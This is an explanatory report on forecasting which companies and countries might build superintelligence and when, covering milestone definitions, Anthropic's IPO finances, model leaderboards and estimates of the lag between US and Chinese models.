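# Who Would Build Superintelligence, Where and When

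## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human experts in virtually every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but several companies are trying. Governments have started to treat the outcome as their concern, and a small community of forecasters tries to predict who will build superintelligence first, where and when.

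Neither word has an agreed threshold. Some people already apply "AGI" to Gato, a single model that handles many different tasks, though most reserve the term for at least human-level competence, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk. Definitions also differ over whom the machine has to match. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard and measures AI systems against it with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The definition requires a system to match that adult in every area tested, and the models of 2025 fell short because they did well where knowledge mattered but badly at storing long-term memories, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

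*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. That may well be the better scientific approach, but most published forecasts measure AI against humans, so comparing them requires using that standard.

The unevenness of AI abilities matters more for forecasting than the exact threshold for superintelligence. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, described these abilities as "spiky" in a talk reported by NDTV. He said that AI systems are already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics, but that their common sense is still unreliable. A system could therefore become superhuman at one consequential skill, such as AI research, well before it passes any test of general intelligence.

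US government documents now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official claim that America leads in super intelligence is a claim about AI in general. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains. The order keeps the old statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including a spam filter. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

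### How developers make such systems, and how others measure them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting those numbers, using huge quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. Running the model means applying the trained numbers to a new request, such as correcting a letter. Both use compute, or processing power, which is measured in operations, chips or the megawatts the chips draw.

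Training produces a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips to run it has the model's capabilities, even if someone else paid to train it. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it secret and sell access to the model. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is an organisation whose best model is the most capable in existence or close to it.

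Two yardsticks recur in the debate. The first comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests leading models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's time-horizon chart as an obsession among researchers and on Wall Street. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes for them. The tasks must be ones a computer can mark right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage much shorter stretches of real, messy work.

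The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI, a research institute, combines a model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. The points have no natural unit, so the index is useful mainly for showing how fast scores rise. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the frontier score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, a developer five points below the leader is about four months behind.

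### The ladder of milestones

The AI Futures Project largely stopped using the term "AGI" because it is so loosely defined, and defined a series of narrower milestones instead. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a test for each one. Each test is based on what the system could do if it were dropped into the present day.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of an AI company's programming | Using 5% of the company's compute, AIs alone are as productive as its human coders alone |
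| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of the company's AI research | The company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI research far beyond any human's | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |
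| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than anyone | It does those jobs with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

Research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, separates a SAR from an Automated Coder. A SAR need not be any good at law or medicine. The milestone matters because an AI that can do all of AI research can work on its own successor, which can then work on the next, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter thezvi that this loop has no single starting moment, but he thinks it is useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to ASI sometimes takes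 months, and sometimes progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

The "twice the lead" tests have a precise meaning. Imagine an endless supply of people like the ones in question, find the percentile *p* at which the AI would fall among them, and convert it to standard deviations above the median, *s* = Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The milestone arrives when

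*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)].

The median is set at zero, so the AI must score three times as high as the best human. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach. No exam could establish that directly. TED-AI is easier to check, at least in principle, because somebody could go through the jobs one at a time. It also requires that the AI be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once on half of America's AI compute, which rules out a system that can do every job but needs far too much compute to do so.

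Two people can accept every number in the same forecast and still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, because they define the word differently. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Suppose two readers accept this forecast and are asked whether there will be superintelligence before 2028. The first follows Mowshowitz, who uses the word for a SAR as well as for TED-AI, and answers "probably". The second keeps the word for the ASI rung. Any ASI would also pass the TED-AI test, so ASI can be no more likely than TED-AI and is presumably less likely, and this reader answers "perhaps, but I wouldn't count on it".

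The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do nearly every job, so some of the gap must come from how people respond to the phrasing. Careful drafting doesn't fully prevent this. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and other experts to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress, and still found signs in the written answers that some forecasters had interpreted the concepts differently.

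### Who, where and when

"Who" can refer to the party that trains the system, owns it, commands it or copies it next. A company's engineers may do the training while its investors hold the shares and a government claims the right to direct how the company uses the result. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, describes a branch in which the AI does as its makers intend and power falls by default to a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. If the system did not reliably follow human intentions, there might be nobody in command of it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for any SAR that a company trains soon, and possibly its weights as well. So even if we knew that an American company would train the first system, we would know very little about who would have one a few months later.

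"Where" is also ambiguous. Suppose staff in San Francisco and London train a model in a Texas data centre, on chips made in Taiwan, for a company incorporated in Delaware. All of those places are defensible answers, and which one to give depends on the purpose. The data centre's location matters most to someone worried about electricity or sabotage, the chip factory's to someone designing export controls, the staff's to a recruiter or a spy, and the legal jurisdiction to a legislator.

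The earliest answer to "when" is the date a system first exists inside a company, which outsiders may not notice. In another thezvi post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration in progress shows up only when one counts them. Public release comes later, if it comes, and wide effect comes later still. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) claims that even if all AI progress stopped today, institutions and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb what companies have already deployed. The article offers no calculation for that figure, but the distinction between release and wide effect doesn't depend on it. A forecaster whose numbers readers debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI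 as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* makes separate forecasts for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge work and AI that actually does half of those jobs.

Mowshowitz adds a date, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. People could easily miss it, and it might come before any public release.

### From one machine to a contest

Early writers had little need for these distinctions. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a first "ultraintelligent machine" that would design better machines, but he hardly considered who would build it or in which country. The first serious attempts at dates also left out the builders. The AI Futures Project recounts that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and asked when computers would catch up. In 1988 Moravec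 expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999. Since 2001, Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

The identity of the builder became important once people began to argue about the speed of takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff, in which a single project might pull away from the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed what such a frontrunner could do with its lead. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued for a slower takeoff, which would leave rivals more time to keep up. Yudkowsky and Christiano were writing before training a leading model required industrial-scale data centres. The expense of those data centres has narrowed the field to large companies and the states that host, supply or regulate them, and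 the question is now about a contest among them.

### Probabilities over pathways

A development pathway is one possible course of events, specified by who builds the system, where, when and by what technical route. *AI 2027* describes one pathway in full, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is ahead of a Chinese rival. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the team was never confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Many readers had taken the scenario as a prediction that it would. When it was published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, thought 2027 was the single most likely year (his mode). His median, the date by which he gave even odds, was 2028, and other team members had later medians. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

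Forecasts also depend on assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown for their November 2026 numbers, so those numbers don't reflect how likely a pause is. Someone who expects a pause should forecast later dates from the same evidence.

The questions of who, where and when can't be answered separately, because the answer to one affects the probabilities of the others. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before 2030, and that an American company is 90% likely to be first if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't. The overall chance that an American company is first is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 75%. If 2030 arrives without superintelligence, that chance drops to 60%, even if nothing about any company has changed. A useful answer therefore gives probabilities for whole pathways, including those in which nobody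 builds superintelligence, rather than a single name and date.

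## Which companies could build it?

Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2017, was the first attempt to list everyone trying to build AGI, with a focus on risk and policy. It counted 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries.

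Nearly all of the increase in those totals came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues also applied their new methods to 2017 and found 70 projects active that year. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had started, so the field had grown by two projects.

The researchers found projects in the AGI community's journal and conference proceedings, on the web, in company databases, on code-sharing sites and through readers' suggestions. They counted a project as active if it had posted any visible update in the previous three years, even if the update showed no progress on AGI. They classified each project by institution type, country, size, military connections, stated goals, attention to safety, and whether it published its code. Only explicitly stated goals counted, so most of the companies on the list aren't classed as seeking profit.

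The four projects with the most staff on the 2020 list were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two were academic efforts in Lausanne to model the brain, and both have since ended. OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) are still among the leaders. The list predates Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI and Mistral, both founded in 2023. It includes Uber's AI laboratory, dozens of very small companies, and Facebook (now Meta) for a research project called CommAI.

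The surveys' biggest omission was groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models. Fitzgerald and colleagues deliberately excluded these groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and including them would have overwhelmed the rest of the survey. This was sensible for a survey, but it meant that organisations were included based on how they described themselves, when their ability to train large models turned out to matter much more.

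Counting projects also gives a hobbyist and a Google subsidiary the same weight. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew this and recorded staff numbers as a rough proxy for capacity. They warned that the proxy might mislead, because funding, computing power and the quality of management matter too, and projects often don't report them. Still, ranking the 72 projects by staff numbers alone put two of today's three leaders in the top four. A project's size was a better clue than the number of projects, and the resources that the surveys couldn't measure would probably have been better still.

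### What it takes to stay at the frontier

A frontier developer needs compute, people who know how to use it, training data, and enough money to pay for all of these until revenue covers them. Outsiders had to guess at the amounts until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), which included its accounts. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, publish accounts that combine frontier AI with other businesses, such as advertising or rockets. Anthropic's figures are therefore the clearest available, though those for parts of 2026 are interim figures, which don't have to be audited.

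Compute is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That total covers both training models and running them for customers, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of any one training run in those six months. Developers don't normally publish the cost of individual runs. An audited figure would be hard to produce because a final run depends on many earlier experiments, and somebody has to decide which of them to count.

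Developers don't publish full inventories of their chips, and ownership would be a poor guide to who can use them. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all resell its Claude models and also compete with them. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic too. Google designs its own AI chips, but Anthropic is currently ahead of it. Even if Anthropic has the best model in the world, it can still depend on Google and other competitors for the computing power to train the next one.

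It also has to reserve much of that capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $441 billion, presumably because the larger tally includes agreements that are still conditional. Almost no newcomer could afford either sum.

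Anthropic can't pay it from savings. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, which brought in about $79 billion more. This covers roughly a quarter of the larger tally, so the rest has to come from customers or further fundraising.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it was about $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized. Compute cost 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. That change matters more to who can stay in the race than any single total, because investors were paying for Anthropic's compute in 2025 and its customers could pay for it by 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on compute to train the next models.

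Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting rule. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares, and when the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

The cost of staff is harder to estimate. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, so its costs other than compute came to about $8 billion, and salaries were only part of that. Paying staff well doesn't guarantee that they will stay, though. A group of OpenAI employees left together and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week.

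Developers disclose less about data than about anything else. Every developer can collect text from the public web, so this text probably separates them less than the other requirements do. Records of how people use a model for real work are scarcer, and a company with many customers can collect more of them where its contracts allow.

Rivals are raising money on a similar scale. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest-ever share sale, and that SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. These sums show that Meta and xAI are still competing, but they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's half-year bill because the companies hope to raise them or have agreed to pay them over time.

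### The companies in November 2026

Anthropic says its purpose is to build AI safely for the benefit of humanity. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, the core of the business, and notes Anthropic's claim that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The founders control the company through a special class of share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, is supposed to guard the mission, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule it together. The Trust takes over only once enough founders have left.

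It isn't clear how much the mission would slow Anthropic down. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic could keep Amodei's promise without slowing the frontier if its safety checks take weeks, but probably not if they take a year.

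OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It began as a nonprofit, and both surveys still classed it as one. Since October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, and Microsoft is a large shareholder. The events of 2023 suggest that the people who formally control OpenAI may not be able to use that control against its staff.

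Google DeepMind also aims to build AGI, and says it wants to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with extra votes. Google is the only one of the three leaders that can pay for frontier AI out of an older and very profitable business. Alphabet also owns a sizeable part of Anthropic, another of the three, so if Anthropic built superintelligence first and profits still mattered, some of them would go to Alphabet's shareholders.

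At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2025 that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can keep spending on AI even if other shareholders object. Elon Musk has similar freedom at xAI, whose stated aim is to understand the universe. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and raised about $86 billion. Neither company has a model in the top three of the November ranking described below, but both have enough money to get there within a year.

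Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in 2023. It releases many of its models as open weights and presents itself as an alternative to American suppliers. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, became its largest shareholder in 2025. Mistral aims more for European independence than for being first to superintelligence.

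Some of the new laboratories are much more ambitious. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that a safe superintelligence would be its first product. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab the following year. Safe Superintelligence had reportedly raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, enough to pay for about two months of Anthropic's compute at the early 2026 rate. Some of Anthropic's compute goes to serving customers, which a laboratory without customers doesn't have to do. But such a laboratory also has no revenue, so it needs patient investors or a method that uses far less compute than everyone else's.

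### How long does a lead last?

Anthropic released a new flagship model in November 2026, and OpenAI released one eight days later. Google released three Gemini 4 models between November 10 and 18. The table combines release dates and prices from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Most of the scores come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), but the score for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Google's own announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Prices are per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table leaves out Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest of Google's three models.

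| Released | Model | Developer | Index score | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $8 / $40 |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | $2 / $10, doubling in December |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | $8 / $40 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | $2 / $10 |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | $3 / $15 |

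Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the first three places, four points apart. The index has its own scale, so the ECI's rule that five points are worth about four months doesn't apply. But within a couple of months of releasing its September flagship, OpenAI had a new model, Sol, that matched the flagship's score at about a sixth of the cost per task.

Which company leads also depends on the test. In the results released with Fable 5.2, the model beat the older GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on a demanding programming benchmark, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported, but Carbon was better at automating business workflows. On a test of scientific computing, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%. Eight days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had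 improved on its predecessor's score by nine points. If both companies ran the test in the same way, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 77%, ahead of Mythos 5.2.

Most of these figures come from the developers, who choose which comparisons to publish. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. That comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a fallback model. Anthropic was still ahead on the independent index, which is better evidence.

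November was busy but not unusual. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held the position for about seven weeks. A simple model shows how little the current leader's name would tell us if that continued. Suppose that three equally strong companies compete, and that at each change the lead passes at random to one of the two that don't have it. After *n* changes, the chance that the original leader is in front is

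1/3 + (2/3) × (−1/2)ⁿ.

The chance that today's leader is in the lead is zero after one change of leader and 50% after two. After seven changes, or about a year, it is 33%, about the same as for each of the other companies, so knowing who leads today would not help predict who leads next November.

Real companies aren't equally strong, so naming a single company is somewhat informative. Knowing which three companies are near the front is more useful, because only a company near the front can take the lead. Changes in public rankings partly reflect when companies choose to release their models, and their unreleased models could rank differently and change order less often. An outsider therefore can't tell from public rankings alone which company is really ahead.

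### Has anyone put odds on the winner?

There seems to be no good published forecast of which company will be first to superintelligence. A good one would define the milestone, list the companies, specify how a merger between two of them would be counted, and report how many people took part and when. Prediction markets take bets on which company will top a particular leaderboard at the end of a month, but that is a much easier question, and the turnover just described is a reason not to extrapolate from the answer to several years ahead. *AI 2027* uses a fictional leading company rather than predicting which real one will lead.

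Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of how likely the company is to build superintelligence. Investors paid $83 a share on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which valued it at around $2 trillion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). The price rose by about a third overnight, although nobody had learned anything that made Anthropic a third more likely to build superintelligence.

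Even a steady price couldn't be turned into a probability. Suppose, very crudely, that the first company to build superintelligence will be worth some amount *W*, that the others will be worth nothing, and that Anthropic has a probability *p* of being first. Then its value today should be about *p* × *W*, and the forecast needs *p* alone. A value of $2 trillion fits a 20% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 50% chance of being worth $4 trillion equally well. Investors may also be buying Anthropic for its sales of programming tools, without having any opinion on superintelligence.

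Dividing the probability among companies is a matter of judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should share most of the probability that goes to Western companies. Meta and xAI should get less, but still well above zero, and the new laboratories should get less than either. The public evidence isn't good enough to rank the first three with any confidence. Chinese developers need a separate assessment because chips and government policy affect them differently.

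### Is there a finish line?

The economist Jason Furman has argued that the AI race has no finish line. On that view, asking who will build superintelligence first is a bit like asking who won the race to build computers. One company is ahead for a while, others catch up, and most of the benefit goes to whoever uses the technology well.

The prices of AI companies seem to be evidence against this. Suppose that investors in Anthropic, valued at $2 trillion, want a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 3% a year indefinitely. The standard formula for valuing a steadily growing company divides next year's profit by the difference between those two rates. To justify its valuation, Anthropic would need a profit of 0.07 × $2 trillion, or $140 billion a year. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, which comes to about $7 billion a year. Investors must expect profits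 to become about 19 times as large, which is difficult if competitors match every new model within weeks and force the price down.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes a price war in which Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra the same as Fable 5.2. Companies behave this way when customers can easily switch, which supports Furman's argument.

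Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026 and that this slowed its growth, though he notes a claim that people also use AI less in those months. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45% in three months, so the market may be growing fast enough to reward several companies at once.

Investors can value a company highly without expecting it to be the only winner. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its own IPO in June, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, although much of that was for rockets and satellites. Many of the largest technology companies also own shares in one another's AI businesses. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, agreed to buy $10 billion of stock in Anthropic's IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A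 Share In $81.3B Debut*. A fund manager whom Moran quotes expects Anthropic to win "a large slice of the opportunity", which suggests that the manager expects other companies to win some of it too.

The disagreement is about whether a lead in AI helps a company extend that lead. So far it has helped only a little, because revenue buys compute but is split among several companies, and each of them keeps catching up. Recursive self-improvement could change that. Suppose a company builds a SAR seven weeks before its rivals, and the SAR makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rivals have their own SAR, the company has done the equivalent of 70 weeks of research at the old speed, and it is still moving faster because its newer systems are better. If the SAR only doubles the speed of research, the same head start equals 14 weeks of research at the old speed, and a rival might catch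 up as rivals have before. Furman's view fits the race so far, but a large enough speed-up would give the race something close to a finish line, and a seven-week lead could then be enough to win.

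## Could China's developers catch up or lead?

China is the only country apart from the United States where several well-funded developers compete near the frontier. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, are both in Beijing. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent fund their AI from their large internet businesses, much as Google and Meta do. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can easily test them.

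According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Catching up is easier than taking the lead, because a developer can copy the leader only until it catches up.

### How far behind are they?

A lag is the time between a leading model reaching some score and a follower reaching the same score. If *T*(US, *s*) is the date when an American model first scored at least *s*, and *T*(China, *s*) is the date when a Chinese model first did, then

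lag = *T*(China, *s*) − *T*(US, *s*).

For example, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag on those tasks was four months. Measuring lag in months lets people compare results from tests with different scales. The current lag grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, and then drops, so some of the variation that Epoch AI found is probably just timing.

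The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5. The method comes from research on school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

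and the evaluators look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. They gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the scale they used, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had odds about 12.5 times as good. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

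DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. Five months earlier, CAISI (2025) had said the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lead changes quickly within China too.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a smaller lag but tested only cyber skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

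That is how AISI arrived at a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. In the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of cyber skills, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

| Estimate by | Chinese models | Test | Lag |
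|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 27, 2026). The article's nine-month figure is a projection of what could happen if copying from American models becomes harder. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had been only four months behind on average since January 2026. A lag of four to eight months fits nearly all of this evidence.

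### Why the real gap could be larger or smaller

DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI got a different answer because it included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, two of which used questions that aren't public. In a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. Developers choose which results to publish, and questions that have been online for a long time can end up in training data.

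CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs America's export controls, so it has a stake in the result. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, also looked better in its developer's tests than in government tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). In the same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

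A small difference in scores can hide a long lag. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation from October 2026 that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a difference of 28%. New American models explain some of the change, but the choice of test also matters, because the leader has little room to be ahead on a test where every good model scores above 80.

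The true lag is also longer than the measured one if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

AISI's method also makes the lag look too long. AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also gave every model the same amount of text to work with rather than the same budget. A full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, though the extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

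Even a perfectly measured lag shows only how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. Suppose the American frontier keeps rising by 15 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag is about nine points, while Chinese models improve by ten points a year. Chinese models would then need ten and a half months to reach today's American level, and the lag would keep growing.

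### Chips

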